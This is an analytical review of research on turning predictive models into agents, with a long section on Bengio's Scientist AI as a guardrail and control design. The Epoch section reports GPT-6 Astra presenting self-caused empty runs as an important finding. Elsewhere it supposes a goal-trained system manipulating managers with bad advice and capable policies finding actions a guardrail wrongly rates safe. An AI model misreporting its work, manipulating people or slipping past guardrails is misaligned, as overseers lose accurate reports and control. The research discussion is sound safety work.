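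The gap also appears in more practical work. In *PaperGuide*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe small agents that correctly judge that an answer lies in another section of a scientific paper, but then repeat the search that has just failed. To fix this, they trained agents to draft a plan before acting. Compared with a standard reinforcement learning method, this raised accuracy by only 0.5% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 1.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model, though both also needed fewer steps. Agents trained with another standard method did worse than those trained by imitation alone.

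### Does the action follow from the information?

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar gap inside a model. They had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b move through a small text maze, where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. They trained classifiers to read the state of the maze from the model's internal activity, and fitted a value function to the model's own choices. The belief-action gap is the value lost by taking the chosen action instead of the best one, given the decoded state.

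Over 3,194 decisions, the gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Yet the model's position became harder to decode. In situations not seen in training, the classifiers identified its exact cell 35% of the time before the reasoning and 13% after it. The better choices therefore don't seem to have come from a more accurate internal representation of the maze.

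These figures depend heavily on the fitted value function. Before reasoning, it predicted only 29% of the model's actions in held-out cases, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four directions. After reasoning, it predicted 45%, so the gap may have shrunk partly because the function fit better.

More direct evidence comes from asking the model about the maze at different points in its reasoning. Its preferred action changed 682 times, but in only 14 of these cases, at least one of its six answers about the current situation switched between right and wrong at the same time. In three other cases, the model correctly reported that a wall or door blocked a direction but moved that way anyway.

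### Measuring unused ability

A poor result can mean that an agent lacks an ability or that it fails to use one. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with the score

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

A weak model that uses all its abilities scores 1, and a strong one that does no better than chance scores 0.

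In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each measurement of a block had a random error of about 10%, but the model could measure as often as it liked. To estimate its ability, the researchers first asked it just to find the height of a single block. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres and the model measures well enough to build 17-centimetre towers. If its towers average 16 centimetres, its score is 0.5.

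Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a requested arrangement, but no better than other models when it also had to work out the arrangement. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but its results remained well below what its measuring ability allowed.

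Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, which would compete with the goal in the prompt. Combining several skills may also be a separate ability, in which case some of the low scores reflect a missing ability rather than an unused one. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that their agent coped well with changes that left a task equally difficult, but that harder tasks and irrelevant cues resembling goals affected its behaviour.

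### Does reinforcement learning add ability or bring it out?

If a predictor already has most of the knowledge an agent needs, further training may only have to make it use that knowledge reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this idea by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The models attempted each problem in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning many times, and were scored by pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts.

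The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

Suppose, for example, that a model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems. Training raises the chance to 90% on 80 of them but lowers it to zero on the other 20. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 72 on average and the original solves 5. With 128 attempts per problem, the original solves nearly all 100, but the trained model still solves only 80.

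Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes models more likely to find solutions they could already find sometimes, and does not teach them new ways of reasoning. To check whether the original model's correct answers were lucky guesses, they read its reasoning on 25 school-level problems that it rarely solved. For 24 of them, at least one attempt reached the answer by valid reasoning. By contrast, training a model to imitate a stronger one did extend the range of problems it could solve.

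Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found support for this view in *Spurious Rewards*. They used random rewards to train a version of the language model Qwen2.5 specialized for mathematics. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when the rewards depended on correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the training must have brought out something the model already had. Models from other families gained much less from random rewards, or nothing.

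Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) dispute Yue and colleagues' conclusion in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They argue that pass@k gives the original models credit for right answers reached by bad reasoning. On two sets of competition problems, they counted an attempt only if its answer was right and another language model judged its reasoning correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the original at every number of attempts they allowed, up to 1,024.

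Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that earlier training runs were too short and too narrow. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. On some tasks it solved problems that the starting model had failed at every attempt, though on some mathematics tests the range of problems it could solve still narrowed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum, or planned sequence of training problems, can also take a model beyond its starting abilities.

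The distinction matters less for an agent than the argument suggests. A ferry can't make the same crossing 128 times and keep the best result. Gains in reliability also multiply over a long task. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time would need about 38,000 attempts, on average, to complete 100 steps in a row. Nobody could rely on that system to do the task, even though it can do every step, and training could make it reliable without teaching it any new kind of step.

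The dispute matters more for judging how dangerous a leaked predictor would be. If Yue and colleagues are right, testers could let the predictor attempt a task many times and treat its pass@k as a rough ceiling on what reinforcement learning would achieve. If the results in *ProRL* hold more widely, a long enough training run could exceed that ceiling. Yue and colleagues tested only single answers, and they suggest that training over many turns of interaction with an environment, which is how developers train agents, might also exceed it.

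### Small changes, expensive training

Reinforcement learning can greatly change a model's results with only small changes to the model. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared ten models before and after this training and found that only 5–30% of the parameters had changed appreciably. When they repeated the training and adjusted only those parameters, they got almost the same model.

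In a more extreme case, Morris and colleagues (2026, *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*) used reinforcement learning to bring a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion parameters to 91% accuracy on school-level word problems. They adjusted just 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes in total. Training on worked examples needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same accuracy.

Twenty-six bytes are too few to store much knowledge of arithmetic, so almost all of that knowledge must have been in the model beforehand. That isn't surprising, since its developers had trained it on a great deal of mathematics. The result is much weaker evidence about tasks such as running a laboratory, because the original training data may contain few examples of the decisions involved.

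Even a small change can take a lot of computation to find. According to the Chinese company DeepSeek, the further training behind R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, took about 147,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip), roughly 5% of the 2.8 million used to train the model it started from. For V3.2, released in December 2025 after training that included agent tasks, DeepSeek said that further training used more than 10% as much computation as the original training. xAI said in July 2025 that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of the model's original training.

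Much of the computation in further training goes into having the model generate its own experience. Schmied and colleagues calculate that a game of 50 button presses requires 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words) if the model generates 500 tokens of reasoning and action for each press. Generating them can take up most of the training time. A long programming task may need far more text and still produce only one result, a success or a failure.

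More computing power also brings diminishing returns. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They found that results improved with more compute but eventually levelled off, and that how high they got depended on the training method.

### From video to action

Video predictors start further from being able to act than language models do. Text often records what people decided and why, but most videos don't show the commands that moved a robot's arm or a game character. Hou and colleagues describe early systems that added a second model to supply these commands. The video generator produced a video of a robot doing the task, and an inverse-dynamics model, which infers the action that links one image to the next, converted the video into commands. More recent systems often use a single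 network trained to predict both the images and the actions.

V-JEPA 2, one of the visual encoders in Alrasheed and colleagues' tests, learned from more than a million hours of internet video. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) left the encoder unchanged and trained an action-conditioned predictor on top of it, using less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm. They tested the resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, in two laboratories where they had collected no training data. Given an image of the goal, the robot searched for actions whose predicted result resembled that image. The researchers compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Octo, a policy trained to imitate robot demonstrations.

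| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

Each figure is an average over 20 attempts. Sixty-two hours is very little data for a robot that has to work in an unfamiliar room, so training on video clearly helped a lot. But in the pick-and-place tasks, people still supplied part of the plan by giving the robot images of the intermediate stages, much like the expert's subgoals that helped Alrasheed and colleagues' planners. The results were also sensitive to the camera's position.

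*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to play Minecraft without playing it during training. It trained on about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions. It first learned to predict the video, then to predict the players' actions and the rewards for various tasks. Finally, it practised by reinforcement learning inside its own world model.

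The hardest test was to find a diamond, which can take more than 20,000 actions and requires a player to make a series of tools first. Dreamer 4 found one in 0.7% of hour-long games and made an iron pickaxe, the last tool needed, in 29%. Practice inside the world model improved on imitation alone, particularly in the later stages of the task.

A separate experiment tested how many action labels the world model needed. With labels for only 100 of the 2,500 hours, it predicted the effects of actions nearly as well as with all of them. The experiment tested only prediction, and the agent that found diamonds had learned from recordings that all included the players' actions.

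Robot policies from 2026 start from large video generators. In *Cosmos Policy*, Kim and colleagues (2026) further trained one of NVIDIA's video models on robot demonstrations to produce actions, predictions of the images that would follow and an estimate of future success. The policy succeeded in 98.5% of attempts on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with household objects. On RoboCasa, a harder set in simulated kitchens, it succeeded in 67.1% of attempts after training on 50 human demonstrations per task.

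DreamZero, from *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye and colleagues, 2026), also predicts video and actions together. It has 14 billion parameters, and its main training used about 500 hours of recordings of people controlling a robot remotely. In tests on real robots with new tasks and surroundings, it did more than twice as well as leading policies that don't predict video. Its developers then adapted it to a different robot with 30 minutes of data from that robot.

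These systems suggest that predicting video can greatly reduce the amount of robot data needed to learn a skill. All of them still needed some, which fits the finding in *World-in-World* that training on action records helped more than using a larger video generator.

### Guessing the actions in a video

Latent action models are designed to learn about actions from video without action labels. One part of the model takes two successive frames and compresses the difference between them into a short code. Another part is trained to reconstruct the second frame from only the first frame and the code. The code is too short to describe the whole image, so it has to carry what the first frame doesn't reveal about the second, which in a simple video game is mostly the player's move.

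*Genie* (Bruce and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 30,000 hours of video from platform games and allowed only eight codes. The codes came to stand for consistent movements, such as left, right and jump, so a person could play the games the model generated. To control a real game or robot, developers can train a policy to predict codes from video and then use a small labelled dataset to learn which command each code stands for.

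The method fails when something other than the agent causes the changes between frames. Suppose a camera films a ferry from the shore. The largest differences between frames may come from waves, gulls and passing boats, so the code may describe those and ignore the rudder. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* by adding moving backgrounds to simulated control tasks, which made the learned codes much less useful. When they used true action labels for 2.5% of the data while learning the codes, later performance improved more than fourfold on average.

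Chance causes a related problem. If a storm sometimes clears and sometimes doesn't, the code may record which happened, because this helps to reconstruct the next frame. A planner that searches over codes could then pick the code for the storm clearing, as if the agent controlled the weather. The system that copied lottery winners made the same mistake. More unlabelled video wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because the images alone may not show which changes the agent controlled.

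### Equal on benchmarks, unequal at work

Even extensive training doesn't guarantee that an agent will do well at ordinary work. The research group Epoch AI tests leading models on tasks from its own staff's jobs, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research, and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

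*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that depended on judgement. For instance, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Epoch would have rejected or revised every submission had it come from an employee. It had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

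In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on Epoch's index of many benchmarks, but Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher on the work tasks. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

Which of the two models ranks higher depends on the type of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in fields including chip design, law and finance, though it did badly at software engineering.

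## What does a posterior over theories lack as a basis for action?

Developers turned the models in the previous section into agents by training them to imitate skilled action or rewarding them for it. Scientist AI, the design that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose, rules out that kind of training for its predictor. The predictor would have the best probabilities its data and computing power allow, and anyone who wanted it to act would have to add whatever else acting requires.

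### From theories to an answer

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described the design as having two connected parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions.

Each theory gets a weight, its posterior probability, which is proportional to the product of two factors. The first is fit, meaning the probability of the recorded data if the theory is true. The second is simplicity, with each extra bit halving a theory's prior probability, as in Solomonoff's predictor. The answer to a question is the weighted average of what the theories predict:

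P(y | x, D) = Σ P(y | x, theory) × P(theory | D), summed over the theories,

where D is the data, x describes the situation and y is a statement that may be true or false. (If x contains new evidence, the weights change too.)

Suppose a ferry's engine has started to make a strange noise. One theory, that a cover is loose, takes 10 bits to state and gives the recorded noise a probability of 0.1. Another, that a bearing is cracked, takes 12 bits and gives it a probability of 0.2. The first theory is two bits shorter, so it starts out four times as probable. It gives the noise half the probability, so it ends up twice as probable, at 2/3 against 1/3. If the engine has a 1% chance of failing on the next crossing with a loose cover and a 40% chance with a cracked bearing, averaging over both theories gives a 14% chance of failure, while a system that kept only the more probable theory would estimate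 1%.

Nobody can list every theory, so the plan is to train one neural network to generate theories in proportion to their posterior probability. A second network then learns to give the answer averaged over theories directly, partly from examples that the first generates. The result is an approximation that can leave out a good theory if it never came up in training. When the 2025 paper appeared, researchers had tried these methods only on short theories in narrow fields.

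Bengio and colleagues made the design more formal in 2026 and changed how it handles text. A label now marks each training record as either a fact, such as a measurement or a proof, or a communication act, meaning that somebody said something. A web page claiming that the Earth is flat counts only as evidence that somebody wrote this. During training, the system must also estimate whether the Earth is flat, as one of the hidden facts that might explain the page. The paper sets requirements for this labelling but doesn't provide a finished algorithm.

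The labels also affect how easily the system could act. An ordinary language model has a rough policy, because if someone asks it what to do next, it produces something a person might do. Scientist AI answers a factual question with only a probability. But Bengio and colleagues also claim that an accurate predictor of this kind could, in principle, reproduce a language model's next-word predictions if a user asked what a person would be likely to write. Users could therefore still get the same rough policy from it.

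Finally, the predictor is stateless. The same x and y always get the same answer, and nothing carries over from earlier queries unless someone puts it into x.

### Training without a stake in the outcome

If developers trained a predictor on the results of its answers, it could learn to give answers that bring about certain results, whether or not the answers were true. The 2026 design therefore requires consequence-invariant training. In each training run, the dataset is fixed, and neither the training score nor the choice between saved versions of the model may depend on what happens when people use its answers. Developers can later add those outcomes to the dataset for a new run, as evidence like any other. The predictor still learns to forecast consequences, but training never rewards it for causing them.

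Bengio and colleagues express this as a mathematical symmetry. Suppose someone swaps two futures that the prior treats as equivalent and changes every statement about them to match. Training must treat a predictor and its swapped version the same way, so it can't favour a predictor for bringing about one future rather than the other.

One example is a number that goes up or down by one at each step. The published forecast influences the number, so that any forecast between 25% and 75% for "up" becomes the actual probability. A predictor could steer the number to 10 by forecasting 75% whenever it was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above, and every forecast would be accurate. A predictor that must give mirror-image forecasts in mirror-image situations can't do this. If it gives "up" a 75% chance at −3, it must give "up" a 25% chance at 3, which pushes the number away from 10. It could still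 steer the number to zero, which is its own mirror image, so the protection depends on which symmetries the situation has.

The exact posterior always has this symmetry, but a partly trained network usually won't. Training could therefore still produce a dangerous predictor by accident, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set limit even with safety checks in place. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of this is at most

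C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with a similar training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The paper argues that both are small for harms that require many coordinated errors. In its example, a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot would have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000).

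That figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that the errors are independent. One misconception about what harms people could cause all 10,000 errors, and the share might then be close to 1%. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but nobody can calculate C or R directly. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the errors that make them dangerous hardly affect the training loss.

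### What the captain would have to add

Suppose the ferry captain has a finished Scientist AI on board. The captain enters tonight's weather and a six o'clock departure, asks how likely the ferry is to arrive undamaged, and gets an answer of 93%.

Someone using a posterior over theories still has to supply the options, as the captain does with the storm forecast. The 2025 design allows for an extra network that generates answers in proportion to their probability. But a network that generates probable courses of action will mostly suggest common ones, which may not be good.

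The captain also has to supply the goal, since an owner who wanted to sink the ferry for the insurance money could use the same forecast. Bengio and colleagues define a goal-directed system as one that prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. By their definition, a classifier trained with the log score has no goal, but it would have a preference if it artificially gave one class twice as much weight.

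An hour into the crossing, the captain needs a new answer. Because the predictor has no memory, the next query must include everything relevant that has happened since departure. The captain also needs a rule for choosing what to do then, and the first answer of 93% already depended on an assumption about that rule.

Lastly, a statement such as "the ferry turns back" doesn't specify the rudder angle needed to carry it out. For an agent that works on a computer, a few lines of code may be enough to turn a statement into an action. A robot may need much more, as with the video predictors that required extra data to connect images to motor commands.

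Some of these additions are easy to supply. A user can state the goal in a sentence, and a text file can serve as memory. The list of options and the rule for later steps are much harder to supply, because together they are the planning problem that makes Go difficult for someone who knows all the rules.

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe agency as depending on intelligence, goals and affordances (the means to act). Their design keeps intelligence, removes goals and limits affordances. They think removing any one of the three would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI, and they restrict two in case one restriction fails. A user who adds a goal and a way to carry out actions undoes both restrictions.

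### Where actions come in

The design treats actions as things to predict. It uses these predictions mainly as a guardrail that checks actions that another AI system proposes. The predictor estimates the probability that an action would cause harm, and ordinary code blocks the action if that probability is too high. If a safety rule has several plausible interpretations, the estimate accounts for all of them. The guardrail doesn't need a policy because the other system chooses the action and the guardrail only allows or blocks it.

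The 2026 design applies the same check to the predictor's own answers. The system withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold compared with not releasing it. The log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5. An answer that raises the chance of harm from 1% to 2% adds 0.70 to the log-odds, so the system withholds it. The system would release an answer that adds 0.4, but ten answers that each added 0.4 would raise the chance of harm from 1% to about 36%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem, and they have to assume in their safety argument that the total effect of all the released answers stays within a limit.

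They also assume that giving no answer is the cautious choice. That is reasonable for a question about chemistry but not for an autopilot in a narrow channel, where doing nothing could run the ferry aground. For agents, the paper instead calls for a cautious default action, which someone else would have to design.

A forecast can also affect the event it predicts. The 2025 paper's remedy is to ask hypothetical questions, such as how likely an event would be if the system deleted its answer before anyone saw it. In that scenario the answer can't affect the event, but people who intend to act on the answer need to know what will happen when they do.

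The 2026 paper therefore treats each released answer as an intervention. Let q be the probability that the system publishes. A consistent answer satisfies

q = P(y | x, do(publish q), D),

so it is still correct after people have reacted to it.

Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast is below 50%, but a 90% chance if the forecast is higher, because customers panic. Forecasts of 5% and 90% would each be accurate if published, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. In the 2026 design, code in the scaffold chooses between them by a rule that people can inspect, such as picking the answer with the lower risk of harm. The code therefore supplies the preference for the bank surviving, and applies it to the consequences the predictor gives for each answer.

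### Does asking about actions produce a policy?

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that an honest predictor could do more than check actions. A user could ask how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and "just produce a policy out of it". The policy would be to ask about every available action and take the one most likely to achieve both goals.

The answers depend on who acts afterwards. Suppose a player makes two moves in a short game. After move A, there are eight possible second moves, one that wins 90% of the time and seven that each win 10% of the time. After move B, there are two, which win 60% and 40% of the time. An ordinary player chooses the second move at random, and an expert always chooses the best one.

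| Who chooses the second move | Chance of winning after A | Chance of winning after B | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary player | 20% | 50% | B |
| Expert | 90% | 60% | A |

"How likely is move A to win?" therefore has no single answer. If the query doesn't specify the later player, the predictor has to average over the people who might be playing, and A comes out ahead only if more than half of them are experts. (This assumes that the query treats the move as an intervention, so that playing A doesn't count as evidence of an expert.)

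Suppose a beginner uses the recipe for both moves, with queries that assume ordinary later play. The predictor gives A a 20% chance of winning and B a 50% chance, so the beginner plays B. Nobody acts after the second move, so the second query is unambiguous, and the beginner picks the move that wins 60% of the time. The 50% forecast was correct for an ordinary player, but the beginner did better by consulting the predictor again. The beginner still missed the 90% chance available after A.

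This is an example of policy improvement, a standard result in reinforcement learning. Let V(s) be the chance of success from situation s if some policy chooses every action. Let Q(s, a) be the chance if the agent takes action a first and the policy chooses everything after that. The recipe takes the action with the highest Q(s, a). The policy's own choice is one of the options, so

max over a of Q(s, a) ≥ V(s).

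Using the recipe once and then returning to the old policy is therefore at least as good as following the old policy throughout. The same argument applies to each later action, so using the recipe at every step can't be worse either, provided the predictor's answers are correct.

But the recipe is only a one-step improvement on the policy it assumes. To do better, someone has to ask the questions again, assuming that the later player uses the first version of the recipe. In the example, the answers become 90% for A and 60% for B, so the player now chooses A. Two rounds are enough for two moves. In general, k rounds guarantee the best choices only when at most k decisions remain, so a task with 100 decisions could need 100 rounds, though many would need far fewer.

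The later rounds require predictions about a player who isn't in the records. One way to get them is to let the improved policy act, in the world or in a simulation, and train the predictor on the results. The other is to search through the possible later moves each time the agent has to act. AlphaGo Zero used both methods.

### Asking for the best possible play

A user might try to avoid all these rounds by asking how likely the goal is to be reached if every later move is the best possible. For a game with known rules, that question has a definite answer, and an ideal posterior would include it. A real predictor has to compute or approximate the answer, which requires planning that is just as difficult. Bengio and colleagues don't assume that their predictor will find every consequence of what it has learned, because some take too much computation to work out.

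If the theories disagree, "best possible play" can also be misleading. Suppose a safe has 100 possible codes and allows one attempt. Under each theory about the code, the best play is to enter that code, which always works. Averaging over the theories gives a 100% chance of success, but someone who doesn't know the code has a 1% chance. The query has to be about the best play by someone who has only the information the agent will have when it acts. That requires forecasting what the agent will learn and how it will use each piece of information, as in the problem of planned exploration.

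Choosing the plan with the highest estimate also exposes the recipe to the optimiser's curse. Including the safety goal in the question doesn't solve this, and it doesn't guarantee caution even if every estimate is right. Suppose one plan has an 85% chance of achieving both the user's goal and the safety goal, and a 10% chance of causing harm. Another has a 60% chance of achieving both and no chance of causing harm. The first plan has the higher estimate, so the recipe selects it, and a user who finds a 10% risk of harm unacceptable still needs a guardrail to block it.

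In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio warned that if the policy and the guardrail are built separately, a capable policy could find actions that the guardrail wrongly rates as safe, much as people find prompts that get past a chatbot's safety training. He plans to train the two together, as one neural network that answers different kinds of questions. The network would also estimate how reliable its own answers are, and training would keep the policy from relying on actions where the guardrail's ratings are uncertain.

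That could make the recipe much safer, but it is a further training process. So Bengio's claim is true in a limited sense. Asking about actions produces a policy, and if the answers are accurate, that policy is at least as good as the one the questions assume. If the predictor has data only on ordinary players, that policy may be only slightly better than ordinary play.

### Is the predictor already an agent?

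Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent, even by accident, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve a goal and then doing it. This differs from asking how likely an action is to work, because the user copies a policy from the people or systems the predictor has learned about. It could produce competent behaviour quickly in areas with many skilled examples, but would be less useful for a task that nobody knows how to do.

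They also warn that asking for plans could bring back some risks of reward-seeking agents, even without a reward. If a plan has to achieve a difficult goal and obey a safety rule, a search for plans that seem to do both may find a loophole in the rule.

The line between a predictor and an agent can therefore look arbitrary. Suppose a network rates chess moves by their chance of winning. A newspaper could print the ratings as commentary. The same network, unchanged, would also provide most of what a program needs to play chess, since the program could play the move with the highest rating.

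A predictor and a system trained to achieve a goal still arrive at their outputs differently. Suppose a factory's managers start doing the opposite of whatever an AI system advises. A system trained to increase production could learn to recommend bad ideas, because that would now raise output. A predictor trained on a fixed dataset would keep giving the same probabilities. Forecasts that affect their own accuracy, like the one about the bank, are an exception. Training on a fixed dataset removes one reason for the predictor to manipulate people, even though a program that always acts on its best-rated option is an agent.

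*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, argues that a system unable to seek out information will always lag behind agents that can explore. Its author also thinks that passive data can't identify the correct causal model without causal assumptions. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes generally come before their effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The author answered that a system relying on what people have already written would be a tool for indexing knowledge and not a scientist.

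The commenter is right that assumptions can help. The 2026 design includes the assumption about time, and it also assumes that the causal mechanisms behind future events are already at work in past ones. But these assumptions leave many causal questions open, and answering some of them requires a new experiment. The predictor can help people choose that experiment, so the post's objection is strongest when an agent must run many experiments quickly, or must act just to reach a place where it can run one.

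The post also objects that the system would be unsafe if it worked. Someone could ask how to cure cancer and get back a plan that includes building an agent. A predictor that only gives probabilities couldn't write that plan, but it could rate one highly if a person or another model wrote it. The post does support the short-term proposal to train existing language models to identify what might go wrong with a user's request.

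Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he doesn't expect the predictor to cost much more to train than current models, because it could use the same kinds of neural networks with a different objective and differently prepared data. The version that acts as an agent would need about as much computing power as the most advanced models. He said his group still had to show, at a small scale, that the method makes models more honest without making them less capable. The 2026 paper contains theorems and informal arguments but no results from a trained system, so the doubts about performance remain.

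Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold can supply whatever agency a task requires. It can search databases, run programs and put the results into the next query. If a trained component chooses which tools to use, it should be judged by whether predictions become more accurate, not by its effects on the world. The scaffold can also get proposed actions from an untrusted agent and use the predictor to check them. Bengio and colleagues accept that the whole system may then be an agent, but they want its goals to be in code that people can read, not hidden in a network's parameters.

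This makes the goals easier to inspect, but readable code can still produce plans that nobody foresaw. Even the one-line rule "choose the action most likely to succeed" has results that depend on the available options, the policy followed afterwards and the predictor's errors. The whole system could also get steadily better at achieving its goal, even if each predictor were honest and trained only to fit data. Developers could record what the scaffold's choices led to, add the records to the next dataset and train a new predictor on it.

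In the interview, Bengio said that the same kind of mathematics could also provide safety guarantees for the agent. The paper that followed proves its bound for a single predictor behind a guardrail, and only if training doesn't greatly increase the share of dangerous predictors. It leaves the design of a full agent to future work and excludes deliberate misuse. It also warns that training the predictor on feedback from its own actions would violate the conditions of the proof.
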